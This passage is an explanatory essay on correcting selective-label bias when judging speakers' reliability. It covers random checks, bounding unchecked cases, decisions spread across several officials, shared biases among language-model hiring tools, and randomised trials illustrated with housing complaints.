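Random checks are the simplest remedy for selective verification, but the developer has to analyse them correctly. Suppose checkers follow up all 60 accepted statements and a random one in ten of the 40 rejected ones. In the second world, they might find that all 60 accepted statements and two of the four checked rejections are true. Adding these up suggests that 62/64, or 97%, of all the statements are true. But each checked rejection represents ten rejected statements, so the right estimate is (60 + 2 × 10)/100 = 80%.

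To check its predictions at random, a bank has to lend money to some people it expects to default. Checking a disbelieved statement often risks less, because an inspector can read a boiler's log whether or not anyone believes the tenant. Investigating a randomly chosen accusation can do more harm, both to the accused and to an accuser who may not have wanted an investigation.

If the developer can't check any rejected statements, she can still calculate a range for B speakers' reliability. In the example, the range runs from 60%, if all 40 rejected statements are false, to 100%, if all are true. If she has good reason to think that between 30% and 60% of the rejected statements are true, it narrows to between 72% and 84%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact figures only by further assuming that every kind of case has some chance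 of being checked and that, among similar cases, the choice of which to check is unrelated to the outcome. A prejudiced office may well violate both assumptions.

Valdrighi and colleagues train a model on actual outcomes where they have them and for the worst case within such a range where they don't. They narrow the range by assuming that similar applicants repay at similar rates. In a simulated loan market, the range for rejected applicants started at the full 0 to 1 and narrowed to an average width of about 0.08 over 400 rounds, and the model performed almost as well as one trained on everyone's outcomes. The method still benefits from some random acceptances, because a lender can't learn how quickly repayment rates change as applicants become less similar from only the applicants it chooses to accept. The researchers estimated this using a small group of applicants accepted at random.

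A developer may be able to avoid random checks if different people make the decisions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that cases often reach one official or another more or less by chance. An official who believes a complaint may investigate it when her colleague would have rejected it, and her findings show what her colleague would have missed. This method requires no extra investigations, but it works only where officials disagree, so a complaint that all of them would reject stays unchecked.

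Replacing the officials with language models could remove much of that disagreement. According to *Monocultural Biases* (2026), discrimination in hiring used to vary widely between firms, but models from ten providers share many of the same biases. The paper estimates that 12.2% to 21.7% of applicants would be shut out of the whole labour market, depending on their demographic group. If models also share biases about testimony, a speaker whom one model disbelieves will be less likely to find another that believes her.

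Filling the gaps with opinions is easier but riskier. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using cases where experts consistently agree in place of some of the missing outcomes. That is reasonable when the experts agree because they are right, but if they share a prejudice, the added labels will contain it. A developer could also let the model label the unchecked statements, but the rise in acceptances that Xie and Zhang found can then be very large. With only one new human label for every 20 from the model, it came close to accepting everyone in many of their datasets.

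For models that choose whom to hear from, Wu and colleagues found that appeals to fairness had little effect compared with a concrete reward. They added a bonus for variety, which gave the model one extra point for the first person it hired from a village for a given kind of work, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. With this bonus, almost all the models spread the jobs across the villages more evenly than random choice would have, although Gemini remained biased. More information about the applicants also helped, and age and education helped more than hair colour or tattoo shape. When groups really do differ in how often they succeed, the bonus leads the model to make more poor choices for the sake of variety. The developer usually doesn't know in advance whether the groups differ.

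None of these methods can detect a self-fulfilling deficit, because each measures how reliable speakers are now. Somebody has to start believing them to find out how reliable they would then be. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial for medical models, in which only some doctors get the model and researchers compare patients' outcomes. A developer could similarly have some housing offices treat B speakers as 80% reliable while others continue at 60%, then compare the accuracy of B speakers' complaints a year later.

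During the trial, the first offices would act on more false complaints, because 40% of what B speakers report would be wrong at the beginning. Landlords would bear part of that burden. The other offices would go on ignoring their tenants for another year. The trial would also have to last long enough for tenants who have given up keeping logs to notice that somebody reads them and start again. If it ended after a month, it could find no improvement and seem to justify the old figure.
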